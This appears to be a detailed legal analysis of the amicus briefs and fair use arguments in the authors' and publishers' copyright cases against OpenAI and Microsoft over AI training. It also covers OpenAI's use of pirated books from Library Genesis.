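| Electronic Frontier Foundation (digital rights group) | Defendants | 2407 |
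| Computer and Communications Industry Association, NetChoice and TechNet | Defendants | 2429 |
| Khosla Ventures (venture capital firm) | Defendants | 2439 |
| Former Senator Rick Santorum and former Representative Rick Boucher | Defendants | 2459 |
| Midjourney and Runway (image and video AI companies) | Defendants | 2461 |
| Chamber of Progress, the Abundance Institute and the musician Trevor Lawrence Jr. | Defendants | 2462 |
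| Professor Matthew Sag | Neither party | 2308 |
| Wikimedia Foundation | Neither party | 2361 |
| Professors Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Jon Sprigman | Neither party | 2380 |
| Michael Moritz, venture capitalist | Neither party | 2434 |
| Institute for Intellectual Property and Social Justice | Neither party | 2451 |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | None declared | 2408 |
| Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency | None declared | 2417 |

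The writer Kevin Kelly also filed a brief supporting the defendants, but it may be harder to find. Hendrix's link gives the brief's number as 2112, almost 200 below the next lowest brief number, which may be a mistake.

### Neutral briefs that lean

*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) is formally neutral but mostly favors OpenAI. Sag writes in one heading that the defendants' purpose "strongly favors fair use," and in another that the plaintiffs' claimed harms are largely unsupported. But he also accepts two points that OpenAI's lawyers probably would not have raised: some indirect forms of substitution might count as market harm in the right case, and a company's failure to get lawful access to a work might matter under factor four.

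The Human Consent Foundation's brief leans toward the plaintiffs. The foundation filed it with Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency. The actor Cate Blanchett, the director Steven Soderbergh and the musician Nick Hexum joined them. They told Stein that they advocated no outcome, but they argued that licenses for AI training are workable, which, as Hendrix observes, helps the plaintiffs.

Wikimedia's label is more accurate, because Wikimedia agrees with OpenAI about training and with the publishers about retrieval. Public Knowledge is harder to classify than the other declared supporters. PayAuthors lists it as backing the defendants only in part, and counting it as one of 19 supporters omits that qualification.

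Sorting the briefs by argument would not change the overall balance. If the eight neutral briefs in the later count include those from Sag and the Human Consent Foundation, moving each to the side it favors would make the count 30 to 20, with six still neutral.

### OpenAI's list of 20 filings

On October 30, the last day for amicus briefs, OpenAI published a post called "Fair use benefits everyone," in which it excerpted 20 court filings and accused The New York Times of seeking "an undeserved payday." *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) lists the filers and notes that OpenAI did not say how many briefs were filed in the case or mention any that supported the publishers. *OpenAI Touts Briefs Backing Fair Use for AI Training* (Esfandiari, 2026) also counts 20 filings.

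Not all of the filings on the list are amicus briefs. The last entry is the United States government, for the statement of interest that the U.S. Department of Justice filed on September 1. The list also includes Sag, although he is labeled neutral.

The other entries, in Rijo's account, fall into two rough groups. The organizations are:

- AI Progress
- the library and accessibility groups, with the trade associations that joined them
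- Authors Alliance
- the Chamber of Progress and its co-filers
- the Computer and Communications Industry Association
- the Electronic Frontier Foundation
- Engine and the Developers Alliance
- the Foundation for American Innovation
- Public Knowledge
- Khosla Ventures

The individuals are Lee and Tushnet; the law professor Brian Frye with the journalist Ron Suskind; the management professor Joshua Gans; the computer scientists Mike Knoop, Daniel Lowd and Douglas Schmidt; Kevin Kelly; the library technology expert Gregory Leppert; the composer Michael Wall; the comedian Sarah Rose Siskind; and Santorum with Boucher.

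Including Sag and the government, OpenAI's list names 21 filers or groups in 20 entries, so two of them probably share an entry. The list is still consistent with the Chamber of Progress's count of 19 briefs supporting the defendants. Removing the government and Sag leaves 18 entries, and adding one for Midjourney and Runway, which supported the defendants but aren't on OpenAI's list, makes 19. The matching totals don't prove that both lists contain the same briefs.

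Leaving out Midjourney and Runway is a little surprising, since they are the AI companies in the group with the most obvious stake in the result. Wikimedia's omission is easier to understand, given its view of retrieval.

*Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI's running account of the case, describes the filers as supporting "the longstanding principle of fair use" and its application to AI training. It does not say that they all support OpenAI. That description is fair to Sag, and reading the 20 filings as 20 endorsements of the company would go beyond what OpenAI wrote.

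### Who wrote and paid for the briefs

Amicus briefs usually include a short statement about who wrote and paid for them. In a typical one, Wikimedia said that no party or party's lawyer had written any of its brief, and that nobody except Wikimedia had paid to prepare or submit it. Federal appeals courts require a similar statement so that a party cannot get around its own page limit by writing a second brief under somebody else's name.

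The statement covers only the money spent on one brief, not investments, membership dues, past grants or business partnerships. Khosla Ventures, one of OpenAI's first outside investors, could write and pay for its own brief and truthfully report that no party had contributed, while still having a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. Similarly, a party could belong to a trade association without paying anything toward the association's brief.

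Other amici have stakes that don't involve the parties. Midjourney is a defendant in copyright suits by film studios and artists, as PayAuthors notes, and would like a precedent it could use there. Several of the publishing groups on the other side represent companies that sell licenses or hope to. These stakes are a reason to be careful with what the amici say about their own markets, though they don't make the legal arguments wrong.

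Undisclosed funding has already been an issue in the case, though not in an amicus brief. The plaintiffs had relied on a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human-written ones. On September 23, OpenAI asked Stein to strike the study, saying that the plaintiffs' lawyers had helped pay for it and had not disclosed the funding. OpenAI says the court granted the motion on October 6 and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. Albanese says the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion and the study's author denies any conflict. Citing the study in an amicus brief three weeks later could not have put it back into evidence.

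### Why the score does not count

Stein has to apply section 107 and the Second Circuit's decisions, and the number of briefs supporting a reading of them doesn't make it more correct. The count of 29 briefs for one side and 19 for the other isn't relevant to his decision under any rule of copyright law or civil procedure.

The number of briefs is also a poor measure of opinion. The library associations' brief represents five organizations but counts once, the same as the brief Sag wrote alone. Each brief was limited to 6,000 words, so allies got more space by filing separately than by filing together. This favored groups that could afford their own lawyers.

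Sorting the briefs by issue is more useful. Kang reports that the Chamber of Progress did this and found that at least 44 of the 56 discussed market dilution. Only the licensing market was discussed more. Both issues fall under the fourth fair use factor, where precedent leaves Stein the most discretion and an outsider's knowledge of an industry could help somewhat.

Briefs filed "for the plaintiffs" also differed in whom or what they supported. The Open Markets Institute supported the news publishers, whose case differs in important ways from the authors'. The Copyright Alliance declared support on its brief's cover for the plaintiffs' opposition to the companies' motions, a more modest request than asking Stein to grant the plaintiffs' own motions. If Stein only denied the companies' motions, the Alliance would get what it requested, but OpenAI could still argue fair use to a jury.

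## Arguments from precedent about whether training is transformative

OpenAI and Microsoft defend training largely by comparing it to copying that courts have found to be fair use, such as copying whole books to build a search engine or whole programs to learn how a game console worked. Much of the Copyright Alliance's brief (ECF 2359) disputes those comparisons. The Alliance accuses the defendants of trying to "extract categorical holdings where there are none," since fair use depends on the facts of each case.

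Its argument about transformative use has four steps:

1. Training does not serve a transformative purpose.
2. Even if it did, that would not decide the case.
3. The Supreme Court significantly undermined the older decisions that the defendants cite when it decided *Warhol* in 2023.
4. Those decisions involved different facts anyway.

Stein could think training is transformative and still accept many of the briefs' other arguments. Only Supreme Court and Second Circuit precedents bind him, so he has to give those more weight than the others.

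| Decision | Court | Binds Stein? | Was the copying fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) | Ninth Circuit | No | Yes |
| *Sony v. Connectix* (2000) | Ninth Circuit | No | Yes |
| *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) | Ninth Circuit | No | Yes, for thumbnails |
| *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007) | Ninth Circuit | No | Probably, for thumbnails |
| *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) | Second Circuit | Yes | Yes |
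| *Google Books* (2015) | Second Circuit | Yes | Yes |
| *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) | Second Circuit | Yes | No |
| *Google v. Oracle* (2021) | Supreme Court | Yes | Yes |
| *Warhol* (2023) | Supreme Court | Yes | Factor one favored the photographer |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) | California trial court | No | Yes, for training |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) | California trial court | No | Yes, on the evidence in that case |
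| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) | Third Circuit | No | No |

### What *Warhol* changed

In 1984, *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to use her portrait of Prince as the basis for one illustration. Andy Warhol made the illustration and 15 other versions. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's publisher, Condé Nast, put one of those other versions on the cover of a tribute issue, paying the Warhol Foundation $10,000 and Goldsmith nothing.

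The foundation argued that Warhol had given the portrait a new meaning. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that this did not make factor one favor the foundation, because both pictures illustrated magazine stories about Prince and the foundation was licensing its version commercially. The Court ruled only on factor one and the 2016 license, and it left open whether Warhol had been free to make the pictures. Law360's *Backers Of Meta, Authors Clash Over Fair Use In AI Training* describes the decision more broadly, as a ruling that the silkscreen was not fair use "regardless of how transformative."

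After *Warhol*, a lot depends on how a judge describes the purpose of a use. OpenAI says it copied novels to learn the patterns of language. Its critics can say that it copied them to produce prose for people to read, which novelists also do. Both descriptions are true, but nobody read the copies that OpenAI's software processed during training. The first step of the Alliance's argument therefore probably works only if Stein treats the finished model's writing as part of the same use.

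The second step is much safer. In *TVEyes*, which the Alliance cites, a company recorded the broadcasts of more than 1,400 channels and let subscribers search the transcripts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The Second Circuit found the service at least somewhat transformative because it helped people find material that was otherwise hard to find. It still rejected fair use, because TVEyes was providing Fox's programs to paying customers without paying Fox. A defendant in New York can therefore do fairly well on the transformative question and still lose. Chhabria took a similar view in *Kadrey*.

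To support the third step, the Alliance cites a 2019 study by the law professor Jiarui Liu, who read every reported decision on transformative use up to the start of 2017. Defendants won 94 percent of the cases in which the court settled the fair use question and found the use transformative. This result shows how much that finding mattered before *Warhol*, but it isn't evidence that the courts decided any particular case wrongly.

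*Warhol* mainly weakened the idea that a new meaning or style is enough to make a use transformative. The Second Circuit did not rely on that idea in *Google Books*, where Google had added no new meaning to the books. The Supreme Court cited *Google Books* with approval in *Warhol*, and the Second Circuit still treated it as good law in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* in 2024.

Stein has little freedom to conclude otherwise. In *United States v. Emmenegger* (2004), Gerard Lynch, then a trial judge in the same courthouse, explained that a trial judge must follow a Second Circuit precedent unless that court overrules it or the Supreme Court has undermined it so badly that the Second Circuit will almost inevitably overrule it. The Supreme Court has not come close to undermining *Google Books* that badly.

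*Warhol* does help the plaintiffs in another way, because the Court asked what justified the copying. The Second Circuit made that question central to *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), in which a subscription website had republished a photograph without commenting on it. Pierre Leval, who wrote both that opinion and the one in *Google Books*, found no justification in the website's claim that it was illustrating a trend. OpenAI must also justify its copying, though it has a better justification than the website did.

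### A search index and a model that writes

Google began scanning library books in 2004 without asking the authors, and had copied more than 20 million by the time the Second Circuit ruled. A search for a phrase returned a list of books that contained it, with up to three snippets from each book, each about an eighth of a page long. Google permanently blocked one snippet on each page and one whole page in every ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries or cookbooks, where a few lines might be all the reader wanted.

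The Second Circuit held that Google had copied the books to provide information about them, which was different from the authors' purpose. Snippets helped users judge whether a book was relevant without giving them enough of it to read. The court accepted that Google had to copy every word to make the search work, and it did not treat Google's profit motive as a reason to deny fair use. But it said the dispute tested the boundaries of fair use.

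A reader looking for novels that mention a sword made from a meteorite can search Google Books, which gives titles and a few lines from each. If the same reader asks ChatGPT for a story about such a sword, the model writes one, usually without naming any novel.

| | Google Books | OpenAI's models, without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| What the company copied | Whole books, from libraries | Whole books, some from a shadow library |
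| What the system uses to answer | An index that records which words appear in which book | Parameters shaped by all the training text together |
| What the user sees | The author's own words, in snippets | New text that rarely repeats an author's words |
| Connection to the source | Names the book and may link to a seller or library | Usually none |
| Protection against copying | Fixed blocks on parts of each book | Refusals and filters, which sometimes fail |

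OpenAI's case is stronger than Google's on how much of the author's writing users see. Google routinely showed users sentences from the books, while ChatGPT rarely does. If the first fair use factor is mainly about whether a copier delivers the author's expression to a new audience, training is easier to defend than displaying snippets.

OpenAI's argument is weaker on the purpose of the system. The Second Circuit approved a Google tool that helped people find books, which often leads them to buy or borrow those books. A model that writes stories doesn't help anyone find *A Game of Thrones*. The court's explanation that Google was supplying information *about* the books fits a story generator poorly.

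One part of *Google Books* comes closer to training. Google also offered a tool that counted how often writers used a word or phrase in different periods, and the court had no doubt that copying for this purpose was transformative. The tool drew statistics from millions of books and gave the user no information about any individual book. Training does something similar on a far larger scale. But Google's tool produced graphs of word frequencies, which don't compete with novels for buyers.

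*Google Books* is good authority for copying whole works to extract information, even for profit, but it doesn't settle whether a company may use that information to write something new in the same genre. The Alliance is right that the facts differ, though the difference may matter more under factor four than factor one.

### Image search, Java and video games

The image search cases have the same strengths and weaknesses for OpenAI. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, a search engine copied Leslie Kelly's photographs, shrank them to thumbnails and deleted the full-size copies. The Ninth Circuit held that the thumbnails served a different purpose from Kelly's photographs, as an index rather than as art. It extended this reasoning to Google's thumbnails of Perfect 10's photographs in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, even though Perfect 10 was licensing small versions of its pictures for mobile phones.

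In both cases the thumbnail led the user to where the owner displayed the picture. When ChatGPT answers from its training, it does not send users to the source. The cases still support a narrower point for OpenAI, that a company can copy an entire creative work for a purpose its creator never had. Stein can already rely on *Google Books* for that point, so he doesn't need the Ninth Circuit cases.

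*Google v. Oracle* binds the judge. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming platform that Oracle owned, for its Android phones. The lines were mostly names and labels for common tasks, and programmers had already learned them. By keeping the labels and writing its own code to perform the tasks, Google let those programmers work on Android without retraining. The Supreme Court called the copying transformative because Google was building a new platform for smartphones.

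*Oracle* supports OpenAI in that the Court treated the making of a new tool for creative people as a reason to allow copying, even though Android was a commercial product worth billions. But the Court also stressed that the copied code was functional and further from the core of copyright than most programs, and said it was not changing its earlier cases on subjects such as journalism and parody. The Second Circuit confined *Oracle* largely to software in its 2021 *Warhol* decision, which the Supreme Court later affirmed. The Alliance cites a law firm's article on the Second Circuit's decision. The analogy to *Oracle* is therefore weak for novels and only somewhat better for news, which is more factual than fiction but not functional like code.

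The reverse engineering cases are better for OpenAI. Accolade, a video game company, wanted its games to run on Sega's Genesis console. Its engineers copied the code in Sega's game cartridges, translated it into a form they could read, and worked out what a game needed to contain for the console to accept it, then wrote their own games. In *Sega v. Accolade*, the Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair use because Accolade had no other way to learn the technical requirements in the code, which copyright did not protect.

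*Sony v. Connectix* went further. Connectix copied the PlayStation's built-in software while developing a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. The finished program contained none of Sony's code but competed directly with Sony's console, and Connectix still won. OpenAI wants a similar ruling from Stein that copying behind the scenes is fair if the final product contains no protected expression, even when the product competes with the original.

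The comparison with *Sega* depends on what each company was looking for. Accolade needed a technical requirement that nobody can own through copyright. OpenAI says it was also looking for something nobody owns, the patterns of language. The authors reply that OpenAI wanted good prose, which copyright protects. OpenAI is right that no author owns a style or a pattern of sentence length. But the *Sega* court allowed the copying partly because Accolade had no alternative to using Sega's code, and the authors say OpenAI could have built a working model without their books.

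### Training in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Alsup and Chhabria applied these older cases to language models within two days of each other in June 2025. Alsup called training "exceedingly transformative" and compared Anthropic's models to a reader who hopes to become a writer. He assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorized much of the authors' work. But Anthropic had put filters between the models and their users, and the authors did not claim that any infringing text had reached users. Alsup compared the filters to Google's limits on snippets and said the case would have been different if users had received infringing text.

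Chhabria reached the same conclusion about purpose. He reasoned that people read books for entertainment or education, while Meta copied them to build a tool that could edit an email, translate a passage or write a skit. Meta's expert tried to make the company's models reproduce the plaintiffs' books and got no more than about 50 words at a time.

The Alliance calls the defendants' reliance on both California decisions "misplaced." It made almost the same argument to Judge Chhabria before he ruled in the Meta case, distinguishing nearly the same precedents and, according to Law360, accusing Meta of wanting the court to disregard *Warhol*. Chhabria still found training highly transformative. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity and its allies, including the Writers Guild of America West, later told the Third Circuit in the *ROSS* appeal that both California judges had misapplied *Warhol*.

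The evidence gives Stein a better reason for caution. The longest passage the authors' expert extracted in the New York case, from *A Game of Thrones*, is nearly 40 times as long as the longest one in *Kadrey*, and neither California judge had a record like that. It may not change the answer, since the expert used prompts designed to extract text, but Stein can't simply adopt a finding that the models reproduce almost nothing.

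### The Third Circuit's decision in *ROSS*

A month before most of the amici filed, a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit issued the first US appellate ruling on AI training and fair use, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). The startup ROSS had built a legal search engine that competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the legal points in a judge's opinion.

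ROSS's contractor used thousands of these headnotes to write about 25,000 training memos. If a headnote stated that a landlord may not keep a deposit to cover ordinary wear, the writer could turn it into a question about whether a landlord may do so. The writer then added four to six passages from judges' opinions and labeled each one great, good, topical or irrelevant. The software learned from these examples which passages answer a legal question well. A customer who later asked about deposits received passages from a bank of about ten million opinions, which are free for anyone to copy, and never saw a headnote.

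Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that the purpose and market factors favored Thomson Reuters and the other two favored ROSS. On the purpose factor, Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* quotes his finding that ROSS had used the headnotes to "create a legal research tool to compete with Westlaw." He distinguished the reverse engineering cases because they involved computer code that the defendants had to copy to reach its underlying ideas.

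The Third Circuit agreed that the use was not fair. It described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case," in which ROSS wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used its material for "a highly similar purpose." ROSS had advertised itself against Westlaw at comparable prices, and some law firms had switched. Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train its own AI search feature, so both companies had used them in much the same way.

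The panel noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, "meaning it would not create any new expression." Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court deliberately drew this distinction, and that lawyers expect to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. They disagree about how much it should matter. Madigan (2026) makes the Copyright Alliance's case for a broad reading in the title, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance called the decision a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

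The distinction could help either side. OpenAI can argue that a system that writes new text is more transformative than one that retrieves old text. The authors can answer that they sell new text, so a system that writes it competes with a novelist more than ROSS's search engine would have.

*ROSS* is a difficult precedent for OpenAI because ROSS lost even though its customers saw none of the copied expression. But ROSS's product did one job, which a Thomson Reuters product already did. ChatGPT has thousands of uses, most of them unrelated to fiction. Stein could therefore follow *ROSS* in full and still find training on novels transformative. That finding would be harder to reach for news, because many people ask ChatGPT about current events, although much of the dispute over news concerns retrieval rather than training.

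### Sag's answer on outputs and memorization

Sag thinks the California judges were applying a rule that courts had followed for two decades. As he describes it, copying that does not deliver the author's original expression to a new audience does not replace the original, and is fair use unless it causes significant market harm. He finds this rule in *Google Books*, *Sega*, *HathiTrust* and *A.V. v. iParadigms*. In *HathiTrust*, university libraries pooled their scans so that scholars could find which pages contained a word, without seeing the text. In *iParadigms*, a Fourth Circuit case, a company stored students' full essays to check later essays for plagiarism.

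In his summary of the brief, Sag applies the rule to training. He accepts that developers start by making literal copies, but he treats the whole process as transformative because any single work usually has a microscopic influence on the model, and the model's output typically looks nothing like the works it was trained on. In the brief, he dismisses as "vague assertions" the claim that a model absorbs the expressive value of its sources.

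Sag's rule is the best answer to the Alliance on factor one, because it explains why defendants with such different technologies won. The cases about a plagiarism checker and a game console have little in common except that each defendant copied in private and gave the public something else. The rule's weak point is its exception for market harm. None of the systems in the cases Sag relies on could write an essay or a novel, so the courts had no reason to consider how far the exception extends.

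Sag's treatment of *ROSS* is thin for the same reason. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) called Judge Bibas's finding about purpose "puzzling" because Bibas had acknowledged that ROSS's answers did not reproduce the headnotes. The Third Circuit has since affirmed the result. Sag's brief cites that decision only on page 18, when discussing lawful access to training material, and does not use it in the argument about purpose.

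Sag wants Stein to judge memorization by what models do under realistic conditions. He concedes that a small percentage can be a large amount of text. His example is 0.001 percent of trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. For one trillion tokens, that is 10 million, enough for dozens of novels. But he considers this "mostly irrelevant" to fair use unless the model ordinarily reproduces protected expression, and he would give little weight to what determined researchers can extract with unusual prompts.

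*Google Books* supports him on both points. The Second Circuit found fair use even though Google kept complete copies of millions of books on its servers, so a partial copy inside a model should not defeat the defense by itself. The plaintiffs' researchers had reconstructed part of a book from snippets, but the court gave this little weight because collecting the scattered fragments had taken a great deal of labor.

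The comparison is imperfect because Google chose which pages to block and knew in advance what users would never see, whereas OpenAI cannot list everything its models have memorized and its filters catch only the passages it knows to look for. Sag himself cites research by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that one of Meta's models had memorized almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book. Anyone can download that model and run it without Meta's filters, but people use the OpenAI models in this case through OpenAI's own services. The conversation logs, which favor OpenAI, are therefore better evidence about OpenAI than Cooper's results are.

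Sag goes further than the precedents when he calls commercial motive "essentially irrelevant" for a highly transformative use. The Supreme Court said in *Warhol* that judges must weigh commerciality against the degree of difference in purpose. If training is as transformative as Sag says, the commercial motive will count for little, but Stein still has to weigh it. How OpenAI obtained the books is a separate dispute, which Sag would move to factor four.

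### The law professors disagree

Copyright professors filed for the plaintiffs, for the defendants and for neither party. Lee, who supported the defendants, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that training had produced "sharp disagreements" that now extended to federal judges. In his paper *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, he argues under factor one that training has a "further purpose" of the kind the Supreme Court looked for in *Warhol* and *Google v. Oracle*, because the developer uses the works to create a new technology. *Oracle* supports this better, since the Court there approved copying to build a new platform, but the comparison is again weakened because Google had copied functional code.

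Professors had already argued both sides of this question in *Kadrey*. One group told Judge Chhabria that "copying to create new tools is transformative" and that fair use is about producing knowledge, not fairness in general. Another group, supporting the plaintiffs, argued that training a model on books is not relevantly different from using them to educate human writers, and that education is one of the purposes of books. On that view, OpenAI used books for the same purpose as any reader and, like other readers, had to pay for them.

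Either side can turn the comparison with human readers against the other. If a model learns as a person does, the authors can argue that OpenAI should have bought the books, as a person would, and OpenAI can argue that nobody needs a license to learn from a book they have read. Chhabria accepted neither argument. He said a model takes in a book differently from a person, by learning statistical patterns in how words occur together, and he criticized Alsup for comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write.

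### What New York precedent leaves open

Each brief omits a binding decision that favors the other side. The Alliance does not cite *HathiTrust*, which the libraries won, and Sag does not cite *TVEyes*, which the defendant lost.

The two cases are consistent because HathiTrust's search gave users only page numbers, while TVEyes gave its subscribers the programs themselves. When ChatGPT answers from its training, it falls between the two, giving users far more than page numbers but seldom the plaintiffs' own work.

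Under these decisions, Stein can't reject fair use merely because OpenAI copied whole books or hoped to profit. He also can't accept the defense solely because he finds training transformative. Neither the Supreme Court nor the Second Circuit has decided whether a system's ability to write competing works changes the purpose of the copying that built it. The authors need him to rule that it does, or to count that competition under factor four.

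## Whether copying from pirate sites counts against fair use

Stein could find that training is fair use and still hold OpenAI liable for how it obtained some of the books. Alsup ruled much the same way in the case against Anthropic. How OpenAI obtained the books matters mainly in the authors' cases, and mainly for two of the seven models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

### What OpenAI admits and what the authors allege

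OpenAI (2026) admits that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books downloaded from Library Genesis, and it deleted the two datasets in mid-2022. According to Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026), OpenAI has since recovered versions of both datasets and given them to the authors, who think these versions are incomplete.

Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI downloaded millions of books from more than one pirate source without paying. It says OpenAI returned to Library Genesis after Microsoft invested $1 billion in June 2019, so OpenAI could no longer claim to lack money. It also says that the US Trade Representative had listed the site as a notorious market for piracy since 2017, and that OpenAI has never deleted any training dataset other than its Library Genesis data. Redactions hide the number of books and most of the evidence about what employees knew.

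OpenAI's explanation for the deletion has changed. In March 2024 its lawyers told the authors that it had stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and deleted them "due to their non-use." It withdrew that explanation in June 2025 and later said that any reasons it had were covered by attorney-client privilege. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion because she considered them "likely probative of willfulness," as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported. Stein set her order aside in February 2026 because OpenAI had neither revealed legal advice nor relied on it. The authors still say that legal concerns prompted the deletion, but they have to prove it without those messages.

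### The download as a separate infringement

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It also bought print books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup held that the training and the scanning of purchased books were fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic had kept some of those copies even after deciding never to train on them. Contreras (2026), in a summary of the AI cases, describes the holding narrowly, as being about creating a general-purpose library.

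The authors want Stein to apply a broader rule, based on Alsup's statement that pirating a book one could have bought is "inherently, irredeemably infringing," even if the company trains on it immediately and then discards it. But Alsup added that he did not need to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept its copies for other purposes. OpenAI is right to call the broader statement dicta, meaning remarks that were not necessary to the decision.

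The facts are somewhat better for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI eventually deleted the files. But it kept them for more than three years, including, by its original account, for months after it had stopped using them.

*American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a binding Second Circuit case, may help the authors more than *Bartz* does. A scientist at the oil company had photocopied journal articles for his files, and the court held that Texaco could not excuse the copying just by pointing out that it was a research company. The authors say some of OpenAI's downloads were archival in the same way. The comparison works well for any books that OpenAI only stored, but less well for books it trained on, because Texaco's scientist kept the articles to read, which is what the journal sold them for.

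The brief also cites two of Stein's own decisions. In one, *Byrne v. BBC* (2001), he reasoned that someone who makes an unauthorized copy no longer needs to buy one.

OpenAI replies that the download was part of the same use as the training, relying on *Google Books*. The plaintiffs in that case argued that converting print books into digital files was a separate use, but the Second Circuit judged the scanning by what Google did with the scans. Chhabria took the same approach to Meta's downloads from Library Genesis in *Kadrey*. Sag also disagrees with Alsup's decision to treat the download separately, at least where it is part of an integrated training process, and Wikimedia argues that copying a web page is not by itself a use.

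The U.S. Department of Justice reads *Google Books* a little differently. It points out that the Second Circuit separately considered Google's search function, its snippets and the copies it gave to libraries. Google offered all three to other people, while scanning was a step toward providing them, so OpenAI's download looks more like the scanning. But Google scanned books that libraries had lent it, so the court did not have to decide whether a good purpose can excuse using a pirated source.

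OpenAI relies on two Ninth Circuit cases on this question. In *Sony v. Connectix*, Sony complained that Connectix had downloaded an illicit copy of its software, and in *Perfect 10*, some of Google's thumbnails came from infringing websites. The court still favored both defendants on fair use. Neither decision binds Judge Stein, and Google's software had picked up the infringing pictures while indexing the whole web, whereas OpenAI's employees chose Library Genesis. The Justice Department, OpenAI's most prominent supporter, doesn't defend that choice.

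Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over its pirated copies of their books. Bloomberg Government describes those claims as similar to the download claims against OpenAI. The settlement pays roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 books. It won final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning, so it is better evidence of the financial risk than of the law. Damages for willful infringement can reach $150,000 per work, as Stein notes in his February opinion. That would be more than $72 billion for 482,000 books, but about $29 million for the 194 books in the authors' motion, which OpenAI could easily afford. OpenAI's potential damages therefore depend heavily on whether Stein certifies a class.

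### Piracy as bad faith

The Copyright Alliance argues that knowingly using pirated material "should weigh heavily against fair use." It cites the Second Circuit's 2004 decision in *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* and an article on "unclean hands" by its chief executive, Keith Kupferschmid. Under the unclean hands doctrine, a court may refuse equitable relief, which rests on fairness, to someone who behaved badly in the same matter.

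*NXIVM* is an awkward case for the Alliance. NXIVM sold self-improvement seminars and made participants promise to keep its manual secret. One of them passed the manual to Rick Ross, who ran websites about cults, and he published reports that quoted and criticized it. The Second Circuit said the trial judge should have considered whether Ross knew his access was unauthorized, and it was willing to count that against him. But it held that the first fair use factor still favored him because criticism was a transformative purpose, and NXIVM failed to get an injunction.

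In *NXIVM*, the leading New York precedent on bad faith, the defendant won despite bad faith. The case supports giving OpenAI's knowledge some weight, but the court did not weigh bad faith "heavily." OpenAI also cites *NXIVM*, for its statement that factor four concerns the market for the plaintiff's expression.

The Supreme Court has since made the argument harder to make. In *Google v. Oracle* it called skepticism about the role of bad faith "justifiable" and quoted Leval's remark that copyright is not reserved for "the well-behaved." It did not rule that bad faith never matters, so Stein probably still has to consider it.

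In its 2025 study, the Copyright Office took the middle position that knowingly using pirated works should count against fair use but not decide the matter. That position fits *NXIVM* better than the Alliance's version does. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* contrasts the study with the Justice Department's filing.

If bad faith does count, OpenAI could have little answer to evidence that employees knew the site was illegal. To keep its lawyers' advice private, it told Stein that it would not present a good-faith defense, so it can't offer testimony that employees thought the downloads were legal. This is not an admission of bad faith. Stein explained that a defendant can deny willful infringement without claiming to have acted innocently, and OpenAI may still dispute the authors' account of the facts.

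### Whether OpenAI bypassed a real market

Sag doesn't think fair use always requires a lawful copy. Under factor four, he would ask whether developers could have obtained the books lawfully through an existing, economically meaningful market. If so, bypassing that market may be a harm that copyright recognizes. The pirated source matters much less if they had no realistic way to get the books lawfully.

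He notes that publishers generally weren't selling digital book collections for training at the time. The remaining possibility was to buy and scan millions of printed books, and he thinks the court must decide as a matter of fact whether this was a reasonable alternative.

The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI could have scanned books instead of downloading them. Google and Anthropic each scanned millions of books, so scanning at that scale is possible. But Google had the cooperation of major libraries, and Anthropic did its scanning years after OpenAI's downloads. In 2018, OpenAI was a nonprofit research lab running an experiment that might have failed. If the authors are right that there was a second round of downloads after the Microsoft investment, the answer could differ between the two rounds.

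OpenAI has three replies on market harm. It says every fair use involves some unpaid royalty, so failing to pay proves nothing. It says the authors have no evidence that it would have bought new copies from them, when it could have used libraries or done without the books. It also says one lost sale per title is too small to matter.

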